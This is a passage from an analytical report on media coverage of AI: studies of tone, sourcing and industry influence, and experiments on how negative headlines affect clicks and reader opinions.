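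Researchers also differ in whether they judge the mood of a whole article, judge only the headline, or look for any mention of a risk. Allaham and colleagues found at least one negative impact in 16,312 (38%) of the articles they studied, but those articles were not necessarily negative in tone. An enthusiastic article about a hospital's new software may well mention risks to patient privacy.

### Before ChatGPT

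Fast and Horvitz covered the longest period, searching more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016. Crowd workers rated over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, even after AI coverage increased sharply in 2009. Horvitz worked for Microsoft, but the workers had no obvious stake in the results.

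The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, but such fear remained rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years. Complaints that the field was making too little progress became less common.

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) had graduate students code 399 articles published in five American newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. About 53% mentioned a benefit of AI and 48% mentioned a risk. Among articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Ethics came up in 8.1% of articles in 2017 and 26.8% in 2018, when negative articles also became more common. Most articles that raised ethics did so in general terms, in the headline, introduction or conclusion, and did not examine a particular problem.

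Most of the articles in the pool that Chuan and colleagues sampled also came from the Times, so the choice of newspaper is unlikely to explain their narrower margin. The later years probably explain some of it. Their measure was also easier to meet, since one sentence about job losses is enough for an article to count as mentioning a risk, while a pessimistic rating depends on the article's overall balance.

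### After ChatGPT

On the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, AI articles rose from an average of 132 a month in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 a month in the six months after. To see how the language had changed, they used a program that tags the kind of situation each sentence describes. The word "warning", for example, indicates that somebody is cautioning somebody else. They then selected the tags related to danger, including crime, weapons and deception.

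The share of articles with at least one danger tag in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings became about three times as common relative to other tags. Two annotators read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

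Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that coverage went from seemingly balanced to much more alarmist, but their numbers support a smaller shift. The jump to two thirds applies only to sentences containing danger language, and more than half of the later articles had none. Articles also mentioned AI more often after the launch, an average of 11.8 times compared with 8.8 before, which gave each one more chances to include a worrying sentence. The mix of outlets also changed, because some sites had barely covered AI before. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from the first six months.

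These problems can't explain the whole increase, since danger tags also rose as a share of all tags, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Some of the rise reflects new misuses of AI, such as students using ChatGPT to cheat and criminals using it to write convincing emails. Unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences. These vague threats are better evidence of alarmism, because readers can't do much about a danger that isn't described.

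Over a longer period the change looks small. Paluch scored the emotional language of 14,752 American articles from 2018 to 2024, expecting it to become more positive, but found a slight decline, while language about the future became more hopeful. Tone did not drop significantly overall in the month after ChatGPT's release. Studies of elite newspapers also suggest that their coverage is more cautious than panicked. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a Dutch daily, a Brazilian daily and the Times were more critical between 2020 and 2023 than scholars had assumed, and *Disappointment or hype?* reports a cautious tone in three American dailies.

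### Whether the press singles out AI

Even a clear rise in negative stories about AI would not show that journalists are especially hostile to it, because newspapers cover many subjects negatively. People tend to pay more attention to bad news than to good, and news outlets tend to supply it, a pattern known as negativity bias. To find special hostility, researchers have to compare AI stories with other stories in the same papers.

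*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles about AI with other articles from the same 12 English-language newspapers. (Andrew Piper teaches literature at McGill University and is not the journalist Kelsey Piper.) Four of the papers were North American: The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. The rest came from China, India and the Middle East. A search for AI between January 2022 and September 9, 2024 returned 48,201 articles, including false hits such as stories about Air India. GPT-4o listed three central topics for each article, and Piper and Pearman kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 of the rejected articles at random from each region, 4,000 in all.

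GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then labeled every article positive, neutral or negative. Because a question's wording can affect a model's answer, Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions of the question and assigned one to each article at random. They estimated the probability that an article was negative, given its region and whether it was about AI, allowing for differences between models and between wordings.

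North American articles about AI had a 33.1% probability of being negative, versus 40.8% for comparison articles from the same papers. In the other three regions, the probability was 12.8% to 14.7% for AI articles and 14.9% to 24.5% for comparison articles. So North American papers were more than twice as likely as the others to be negative about AI, but they were also far more likely to be negative in the comparison articles.

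AI articles were less often negative than the comparison articles mainly because they were more often neutral. Piper and Pearman's published coefficients imply that roughly 42% of the North American AI articles were neutral and 25% positive, against about 31% and 29% of the comparison articles. Among articles that were not neutral, the balance of positive and negative was about the same in both groups, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

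Piper and Pearman also had the models write a one-sentence moral for each article and reduce it to a few keywords. Words such as "risk", "ethics", "privacy" and "accountability" counted as cautionary. North American AI articles carried a cautionary moral 15.1 percentage points more often than those elsewhere. The gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 when they left out each newspaper in turn. About two thirds of the original gap is therefore associated with the more negative tone of the North American articles.

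The remaining third could reflect a real North American wariness of AI, beyond general negativity. It could also reflect the word list, which includes "trust", "justice" and "responsibility", words that may sum up stories that contain no warning. The shrinking gap needs careful interpretation too, because the two measures overlap. An article that shows AI in a bad light will usually have a cautionary moral.

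The comparison articles are a bigger weakness. They all turned up in a search for AI, so they are not a random sample of what the newspapers publish. Both phrasings of the tone question also asked how the story represented AI, even when AI was marginal to it or missing. If the models took the question literally, the 40.8% measures how negatively stories portray AI when they mention it in passing, and the study has no baseline for other subjects. If the models answered for the story as a whole, as Piper and Pearman assume, the figure is a rough measure of how negative these newspapers are in general. The models probably did some of each. Piper and Pearman had people check the keywords but report no similar check on the tone labels.

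The study weakens the charge of special hostility but doesn't refute it. About a third of American newspaper stories about AI show it in a bad light, so a founder who reads them may reasonably feel under attack. On Piper and Pearman's reading, people in other fields have as much reason to feel that way. That fits Timothy B. Lee's view that reporters came to treat technology companies like any other powerful industry. The results are for whole regions, so they can't test the alleged order at the Times. They also cover how stories portray AI rather than its makers.

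Negativity varied widely by subject. In North America, stories about politics were the most negative about AI, and stories about law, media and entertainment were also negative. Stories about healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance were generally more positive. If reporters disliked AI in general, their coverage should be more evenly negative across subjects. News organizations are suing AI companies, so self-interest may influence their stories about AI in media, although the lawsuits are also real news.

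### Other countries and other politics

A 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues, which Piper and Pearman cite, likewise found North American coverage more negative than coverage in other regions. By contrast, the earlier *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes American papers as more optimistic than pessimistic and European papers as more balanced, but it rests on only 35 articles about AI and the virus.

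The regions with more positive coverage are not a neutral baseline. One of the two Chinese papers in Piper and Pearman's sample is China Daily, which the Chinese state controls, so its positive coverage of AI is weak evidence of how an independent newspaper ought to cover the subject.

Denmark is a better contrast, because its press is free and its companies are among Europe's heaviest users of AI. Vestergaard and colleagues coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. In trade publications, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, while in national news media 38% were positive and 34% negative. The local press had no negative articles.

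Some of the negative headlines were complaints that companies use too little AI. Vestergaard and colleagues give "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as an example of a headline they coded as negative. They also found 27 articles about companies that had adopted little or no AI, including one about firms in Zealand lagging behind, and coded 78% of them as negative, about a fifth of all the negative articles in the study. Some of these articles, though, described people who disliked the technology, including an owner who gave it up after a strange feeling in his stomach.

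An outlet's political leaning seems to affect what it worries about more than how much it worries. Paluch sorted 14 American outlets into left, center and right and found a similar slight decline in tone in all three groups. For a short time after ChatGPT's launch, though, tone improved more in centrist and left-leaning outlets than in right-leaning ones.

Outlets on the left and right differed more clearly in which dangers they covered. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted the risks in articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Among American outlets, those on the right wrote most about malicious uses of AI, such as crime, and those on the left wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. An earlier British study by Brennen, which they cite, found a comparable split, with the right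 focusing on economics and geopolitics and the left on discrimination and privacy. Conservative and liberal readers may therefore both worry about AI, but for different reasons. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, so their results describe only news that was free to read and still online.

### 2025 and 2026

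Most of these studies stop in 2024 or earlier, but *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It reports that 18.3% were positive, 5.1% were negative, and the rest were neutral. So many probably count as neutral because headlines are short and often just name a company and a product.

The newest figures come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis 2026) reports that 57% of AI coverage worldwide was positive in 2025 and 13% was negative. In the first half of 2026, 47% was positive and 28% was negative.

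| Source | Material | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | AI articles in four North American papers, 2022 to September 2024 | about 25% | 33% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Headlines and subheadings on AI in Danish companies, 2025 | 47% | 21% |
| Sanchis | Coverage worldwide, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
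| Sanchis | Coverage worldwide, January to June 2026 | 47% | 28% |

The rows differ too much in material and method to rank against one another. The last two are easier to compare because they come from the same firm, but its sample changed between them. The 2025 figures rest on 12,000 articles from 37 markets, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, while the 2026 figures rest on 6,006 articles from 45 markets. The different sample is unlikely to explain the whole change. If coverage in the original 37 markets had stayed the same and the eight new ones had supplied a proportional share of articles, about 97% of the new markets' articles would have had to be negative to produce the 2026 figure. Coverage almost certainly became more negative, though the exact size of the change is less certain.

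Sanchis attributes the shift to AI in warfare, cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and doubts about whether AI companies act responsibly. One of the negative headlines she cites was about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Her firm advises companies on their reputations, so it benefits when clients think they have a reputation problem, but her report still describes the dominant tone as optimistic. These counts end before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation led evening news programs to cover the risk of human extinction from AI, so they probably understate how negative AI coverage had become by the end of the year.

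### Negative is not the same as wrong

These percentages do not show that the coverage was mistaken. The clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a real dispute, and an accurate account of it could not have been positive. Ryazanov and colleagues found three times as many warnings, relative to other language, after ChatGPT's release, but part of the reason may be that more people were issuing warnings, and a reporter who quotes a warning correctly has made no error. Showing that the press exaggerated would require an independent measure of how much trouble AI was causing, which none of these studies has. Positive coverage can also mislead, as the magazine profiles of Theranos did.

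Measures of tone also group together stories that make opposite claims about what AI can do. Fast and Horvitz's list of concerns included both "lack of progress" and "loss of control". An article saying chatbots are useless and one saying they may soon escape human control would both count as negative.

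## Whose voices and claims AI stories carry

An article's tone doesn't show where its claims came from. A reporter can copy a press release and put a gloomy headline on it, or test a product independently and come away impressed. Critics who think the press is too close to the AI industry look instead at what prompted each story and whom the reporter quoted. They have good evidence on both points, but much less for the more serious accusation that reporters repeat company claims without checking them.

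### The British figures

The best-known figures come from Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Most industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

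The Oxford Martin School described the last finding as a third of articles being "based on" industry sources, which is more damning and probably a mistake. Brennen and Nielsen describe industry as the largest single group of sources, with about two thirds of sources working elsewhere.

The 60% figure is also weaker evidence of closeness than it seems, because new products are news and an article about a launch can still criticize the product. Brennen and Nielsen's stronger criticism is that journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem, such as cancer or coffee delivery, or mentioned existing disputes about its effects. Brennen linked this to the loss of specialist science and technology reporters. But the criticism is based on a reading of the articles, with no percentage to show how common the problem was.

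Nielsen used these figures again in 2024 to argue that coverage is led by industry and often uncritical. He added a Canadian report, which found that newspapers and broadcasters there treated AI mainly as business news and carried very few critical voices. He also cited a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive about AI and emphasized economics. So his case doesn't depend on his own study. He acknowledged that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. None of the figures he gave measures how often reporters checked what a company told them.

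### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?*, by Lilla Vicsek, Katalin Feher and Dennis Nguyen, is the closest study of how sources and tone are related. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The Journal accounts for that lead, since it stressed benefits in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%. The Times stressed costs slightly more often than benefits (43% to 38%), and the Post stressed them much more often (50% to 29%).

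Few articles made grand promises about AI. More focused on how it had fallen short of earlier promises, as in a Times article about the decline of IBM's Watson. The grand promises that did appear usually took up a sentence or two and came from people developing the product.

Vicsek and colleagues then sorted the articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They included among those with a stake university researchers who described their own systems, because these researchers have careers and funding to consider even if they have nothing to sell.

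| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but they don't show that quoting developers makes a reporter more positive. The subject of a story probably determines both whom the reporter quotes and how positive the story is. A reporter writing about a new feature calls the company that made it, while a reporter writing about police use of facial recognition calls officials and campaigners. Of the articles that quoted government figures or politicians, 63% stressed costs, as did seven of the eight that quoted activists. To separate the effect of the source from the effect of the subject, researchers would have to compare articles about the same product that quoted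 different people.

The table also weakens the claim that reporters merely repeat what their sources tell them. Of the 167 articles that quoted someone with a stake in the story, 115 also quoted someone without one. Only a quarter of the sample relied entirely on interested parties.

These three newspapers are among the best-staffed in the United States, and they published less about AI that year than in 2019. The sample also includes some opinion writing. One of the passages criticizing hype that Vicsek and colleagues quote comes from a Post article by Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team before the company fired her, and Margaret Mitchell. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) covers ten European and American newspapers and found that after the launch, positive AI headlines became about a quarter less common and negative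 ones more than 50% more common, so a cautious tone in early 2022 doesn't show what the tone was in 2024.

### Who gets to speak

Counting quotations leaves out the journalist, whose own words make up most of a news story. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) had eleven coders read 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers. The coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI in an article.

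Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Excluding journalists, business people still lead, as they did in Britain in 2018, with about 36% of the interpretations, but scientists are close behind with about 31%. Most groups spoke favorably of AI, and business people and politicians were the most euphoric. Citizens, interest groups and experts from outside science were the most critical. Ethics came up less than any other theme.

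Zai and colleagues also ran the articles through software, which classified 32.8% of the voices as politicians and only 14.6% as journalists. The software counted any person or institution that was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were saying anything, and it missed most journalists because they rarely name themselves in their own articles. Hand coding is therefore more believable here, and studies that count names automatically may greatly overstate how many politicians take part in the AI debate.

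The large share for journalists could mean that reporters weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions, or that they repeat company claims without attribution. A reporter who writes that a program "spots tumors earlier than doctors do" without naming a source is counted as speaking in her own voice, even if she took the sentence from a press release. Coders who have only the article can't tell the difference. Researchers could check by comparing articles line by line with the company announcements behind them.

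### After ChatGPT

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. She also noticed that the Times called company insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", which suggests that the real experts work inside the companies.

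Her 67% is about twice the British figure, but the two are hard to compare. She counted people in one newspaper over three months and doesn't say how many articles she read. Her sample also included stories such as X's lawsuit against a group that studies online hate, in which company people appear because they are parties to the case. A handful of AI companies had also become a major story by 2024, which they weren't in 2018, so some increase was to be expected, though probably not one this large.

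Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, studied both whom articles quote and whom they blame. They found that articles about generative AI in the Times and the Journal most often discussed its effects on society and the economy, and attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. Research of this kind usually counts governments, companies and other institutions as part of society. Such coverage may therefore reflect badly on the industry but spare the people who run it, since readers can learn that the industry and its regulators have a problem to solve without learning which executive made which decision.

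Critics also look for company influence in the wording of stories, since a chatbot that "thinks" or "wants" something sounds more impressive than one that predicts text. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about large language models, and 742 of those presented the model as an agent, something that acts. Only 144 used words for thinking, knowing or intending (8.8% of the articles about language models and 0.8% of all the articles), and none credited a model with feelings.

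So language of this kind was much rarer than its critics tend to assume. The Times, Singapore's Straits Times and the news agency AFP used it more than most outlets, but its use didn't vary significantly by region. Some reporters were repeating the way companies talk, others were using a convenient shorthand, and some called chatbots "bullshitters", which is both human-like and hostile. Word counts therefore don't show how many reporters had accepted a company's view of its product, and finding out whether the words affect readers takes experiments. Explicit doubt was also rare, with only about 6% of the sentences that had a language model as their subject denying that it could act or think in some way.

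Nguyen and Wischnewski's count of products is better evidence of industry influence. The press largely represented language models through one company's product, ChatGPT, which appeared in 82.5% of the articles about them, compared with 15.7% for Google's Bard or Gemini and 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude.

### Relying on companies and criticizing them

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft a few days before Barakat's sample starts, so it was in court against two leading technology companies while it took two thirds of its quotations from their industry.

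This is possible because the facts and the judgment in a news story can come from different people. A company decides when to announce a product, which figures to release and who speaks to reporters, but the reporter decides what to make of it. Among the 52 articles in *Disappointment or hype?* that quoted only people with a stake, 11 still stressed the drawbacks of AI, and a close reading showed that the journalists had added the criticism themselves. The share of such articles that stressed drawbacks was 38% at the Times but only 7% at the Journal.

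Even a harsh story can depend on a company's most flattering claims. On a Vice podcast, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, discussed "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an inflated claim about a technology and turns it into a warning. Stories that AI will soon replace a whole profession can work this way. The idea is useful but easy to abuse, because many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, and a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Calling a story criti-hype suggests where its claim came from, but someone still has to check whether the claim is true.

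Companies can also dominate a story when it covers no one else. In the Truthout article *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, Roth (2026) complained that news outlets present AI as a race between companies or countries, citing coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He argued that outlets said the case would "shape the future" but ignored the people whose future it was. Truthout is a left-wing outlet and Roth was writing an opinion piece, but he identified a problem that measuring an article's tone would not reveal, because an article can be negative about both Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, without quoting anyone outside their circle.

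By 2026 AI companies were still at the center of coverage, but their role in it had changed. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, reported that coverage now presented them "as the primary custodians of risk" rather than as innovators.

### Access to AI companies

Access journalism is harder to measure because it works through questions that reporters don't ask. Freelance reporter Karl Bode described the crudest form on Paris Marx's podcast, in the episode *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*. An outlet reports an executive's promise of a Mars colony or a sentient machine but leaves out the executive's record of missed promises. Bode thinks a call to an academic would often be enough to fix the story. He also says executives choose which reporters to talk to based on who won't push them. Marx added that the same outlets also run critical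 stories, such as reports about deaths in Amazon warehouses.

Bode blames the rich, mostly conservative men who own the media. Ownership can't be the whole explanation, since The New Yorker also belongs to a large media company, and he and Marx both praised its damning 2026 profile of Altman. Marx also suggests, more persuasively, that a short-staffed website can turn a famous executive's quotation into an article very quickly, which is close to Kelsey Piper's point about story targets.

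Steven Levy defends access to companies by arguing that critics and admirers alike can use the details he brings back, and some good examples support him. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that at Anthropic he learned that employees treated Claude almost as another colleague. When Microsoft invited him in for a story mostly about its success, he also asked for interviews about the European and American investigations into whether it competed unfairly.

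Levy also said, "I actually don't think that AI is overhyped", and explained that anybody who used the models could see how remarkable they were. If his articles seem too friendly, the reason may be that the product persuaded him, rather than that he had access. AI companies may also prefer to let in reporters who already think AI is important. Reporters with access would then tend to be more enthusiastic even if none of them softened their coverage to keep a source.

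Money could have a similar influence. According to the Pulitzer Center, technology companies often concentrated their funding and training for journalists in places where regulators were pressing them hardest. The media critic Jeff Jarvis told a German trade magazine, as The Decoder reported, that AI companies' licensing deals with big publishers are "pure lobbying" and buy silence, by which he meant silence in lawsuits and legislation. Neither he nor the Pulitzer Center measured whether news coverage became more favorable.

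### Who knows most about AI

Reporters can reasonably defend quoting so many industry sources, because the people who build AI systems often know the most about them. Company researchers have seen how a model was trained and how it behaved in tests before release, while an outside scientist may have had no access to it. Quoting fewer company researchers would not automatically make stories more accurate. If Kelsey Piper is right that sociologists tend to scorn AI, a reporter who quoted sociologists instead of programmers would get its abilities wrong more often.

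How useful an AI company's employee is as a source depends on the subject. An engineer at OpenAI is an excellent source on how a chatbot works, but teachers and economists know more about what it will do to schools and wages. The engineer may be an even worse source on what the company will be worth in five years, because he probably owns part of it. Barakat's complaint about "outside experts" is therefore stronger for stories about the effects of AI than for stories about how it works.

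People who know a subject are also not always free to speak about it. Former employees have inside knowledge and some independence, but they appeared in only 32 of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, and 56% of those articles stressed costs. Some former employees have grudges, and others have had a strong reason to keep quiet, like the departing OpenAI employees whose equity Piper wrote about.

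Outsiders can have interests of their own. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a December Semafor article, Tani (2025) reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had been paying for early-career reporters to work at NBC News, Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and elsewhere. Some of Tarbell's money comes from organizations that worry about the dangers of AI. One Tarbell fellow wrote an NBC story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized the company. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell funder. OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding, though not about the reporting itself, and NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and Tani noted that some of its fellows' work had been positive about AI. NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but OpenAI's threats were real regardless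 of who funded the reporting.

A reporter who looks only for sources with no stake in AI will find few who know much about it. It is more practical to ask whether someone without the same stake can check a particular claim, as the insurers' institute did with Waymo's crash figures. An outsider can't check an executive's forecast about next year's model when he makes it, so the best a reporter can do is print his earlier forecasts beside it and say how they turned out.

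## Experiments on headlines and readers

Experiments are better suited than other evidence to measuring how many readers a gloomy headline attracts and whether articles change readers' minds, because researchers randomly assign people different versions of a text and compare what they do or think. Journalists such as Kelsey Piper and Timothy B. Lee have described commercial pressure to write stories that draw an audience, but their accounts can't measure a gloomy headline's effect on readership, and counts of negative articles don't measure changes in readers' opinions. Experiments so far indicate that negative wording attracts slightly more readers, and that one article usually moves general opinions by only a few points on a 100-point scale.

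### What a negative word is worth

The most useful evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a website that started in 2012 and became famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and picked the most promising to test. The site showed each visitor one of these at random and recorded how many people clicked. Because of this random assignment, any difference in clicks too large to be chance came from the headline or from the picture beside it, which Upworthy sometimes changed too.

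Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 22,743 of these Upworthy tests, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015 and covered about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. Many tests had compared only pictures, so they dropped every test with a single headline. They also merged duplicates. That left 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had shown about 205 million times, drawing 2.78 million clicks.

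Software then counted the positive and negative words in each headline, using a standard dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Robertson and colleagues estimated how the click rate changed as the share of negative words rose, comparing headlines for the same story and adjusting for their length and difficulty. They set their hypotheses and methods before receiving the data for the final analysis, so they could not choose the method that gave the most striking result.

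For a headline of average length, about 15 words, one extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and one extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so a headline shown to 100,000 people would get about 1,390 clicks. One more negative word would add about 32 clicks, and one more positive word would lose about 14.

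The average Upworthy headline was shown only about 3,800 times, so a negative word brought it roughly one extra click, too small a gain for an editor to notice in a single test. Other choices seem to have mattered more. For a story about a little girl and some cartoons, one headline got a click rate of 1.10% and another 0.66%, although each contained exactly one word that the dictionary lists as negative. Luck may explain some of that gap, but a publisher would gain more readers by finding a more intriguing headline than by adding the word "awful". A very large site might still benefit from small gains repeated over millions of showings.

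The kind of negativity also matters. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, while words associated with fear lowered them by about as much, and anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to attract readers. Alarming AI stories rely on fear, and these results don't support the idea that frightening words easily attract clicks. Fear may work better for sharing, which other people can see. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negative articles do spread more, so outlets that rely on social media may gain more from negative stories than the click figures imply.

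In 2023 a scholar noticed that some tests in the Upworthy archive had shown certain headlines more often than others, which random assignment should rarely produce. Matias (2024), who helped build the archive, thinks the cause was a cache, a service that stores a copy of a web page and gives it to many visitors. For about six months the cache probably stored one headline at a time, so everyone who arrived during the same period saw the same one. People who visit at noon may differ from people who visit at midnight, which makes the comparison between headlines unreliable. In a formal correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues identified 7,004 tests at risk, or 22% of the archive.

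Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, also found that negative emotion words increased clicks, and its results were nearly identical when its team excluded the suspect tests. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but both teams studied the same website, so it is weak evidence about other audiences.

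Upworthy was an unusual publication that presented itself as a source of positive news, and its headlines became less effective as readers got used to them. Robertson and colleagues examined topics including entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, where negative words helped most, but not technology. Their data therefore can't show how a gloomy headline affects clicks on an AI story. They also compared different headlines for the same story, so they didn't test whether an editor gains by choosing a bad-news story over a good-news one. The study measured clicks, but The New York Times depends heavily on subscribers, who might cancel if its headlines annoyed them. A newspaper could settle much of this by publishing its own headline tests for AI stories, along with figures on which articles readers saw just before they subscribed.

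### Sweat, frowns and bad news

Negativity bias is the usual explanation for results like Upworthy's. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) tested for it in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*. They showed seven BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries while sensors recorded each person's heart rate and skin conductance. Changes in heart rate were used to measure attention. Skin conductance is a common measure of arousal because skin conducts electricity better when people sweat.

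The good and bad news stories included reports on a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild, a war crimes investigation and, for New Zealanders, a group that teaches dogs to drive (Warren, 2019, *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market*). On average, both measures were higher during the negative stories. But according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, not every country showed a statistically significant bias, and individuals varied greatly. Roughly two in five people showed either no bias or a bias toward positive news. Soroka and colleagues concluded that journalists may have reason to reconsider the rule "if it bleeds, it leads".

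A later attempt to repeat the result was inconclusive. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, showed four of the same videos to people in a Dutch laboratory and had usable recordings from 97 of them. Negative news raised skin conductance by less than half as much as in the original study (0.019 against 0.042 in standardized units), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either zero or the original figure. Negative stories did make people tense the muscle that furrows the brow, but participants reported feeling more aroused by the positive stories.

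Neither laboratory let people choose what to watch, so how much their fingers sweated is only indirect evidence of which news attracts an audience. Even if the negativity bias is as strong as Soroka and colleagues estimated, it should affect reporting on every subject, so it can't explain any special hostility toward AI.

### Noticing a slant and adopting it

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how a news story affects people once they have opened it. They gave 1,151 people, who resembled Germany's working population in age and gender, a short mock newspaper article each about robots that work beside people in factories. The article was positive or negative and dealt with jobs, safety or workers' autonomy. Participants first rated the article, for example as reassuring or frightening,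 and then rated such robots in general on their safety, benefits and overall value.

This order of questions separates noticing an article's slant from adopting it. The version people read had an effect of 0.383 on their ratings of the article and 0.050 on their opinions of the robots, on a scale from 0 (the version made no difference) to 1 (it accounted for all the variation in answers). People who had read a negative article rated the robots' value at 56.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 60.0 for people who had read a positive one. The gap was 2.0 points for benefits and 5.6 for safety. So most readers could tell that an article was negative, but it hardly changed their opinions of the robots, and even readers of negative articles rated the robots above the midpoint.

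Brauner and colleagues call their safety scale "perceived risks", but the answers to its individual questions show that people with higher scores thought the robots were safer. This mislabeling seems to undermine their conclusion that negative articles turn risk into a "dealbreaker" that benefits can't outweigh. On a safety scale, the same figures mean that benefits counted for more among people who thought the robots were unsafe.

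Even the small gaps probably exaggerate the effect of framing, because the articles made different factual claims. One safety article said serious injuries could fall by 30%, and its counterpart said they could rise by 30%. Someone who believed either article had good reason to change their mind about safety. Every group read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the positive articles raised opinions or the negative ones lowered them.

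Articles can change opinions much more on a subject that people have barely thought about. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave short texts about AI and the environment to some of 2,142 Americans and nothing to the rest. The positive text emphasized the energy AI can save, and the negative one emphasized the electricity it uses. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (it will help), people who read nothing averaged 8.5. The negative text lowered the average by 29 points and the positive one raised it by 21. Attributing the text to a journalist or a scientist made almost no difference.

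Two people could therefore end up about 50 points apart after reading texts that described real features of the same technology. Anyone who read only one of the texts would have an incomplete picture, like the readers who saw only one side of the Waymo story in November 2026. Participants seem to have sensed this, since those who read either text rated themselves slightly less informed about the subject than those who read nothing.

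The effect was weaker when Brodeur and colleagues asked broader questions. The negative text lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 10 points, a third of its effect on the environmental question. The positive text had no clear effect on these expectations, perhaps because it was mostly about energy use in buildings, while the negative text was about AI in general.

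### Human-like words and warnings of doom

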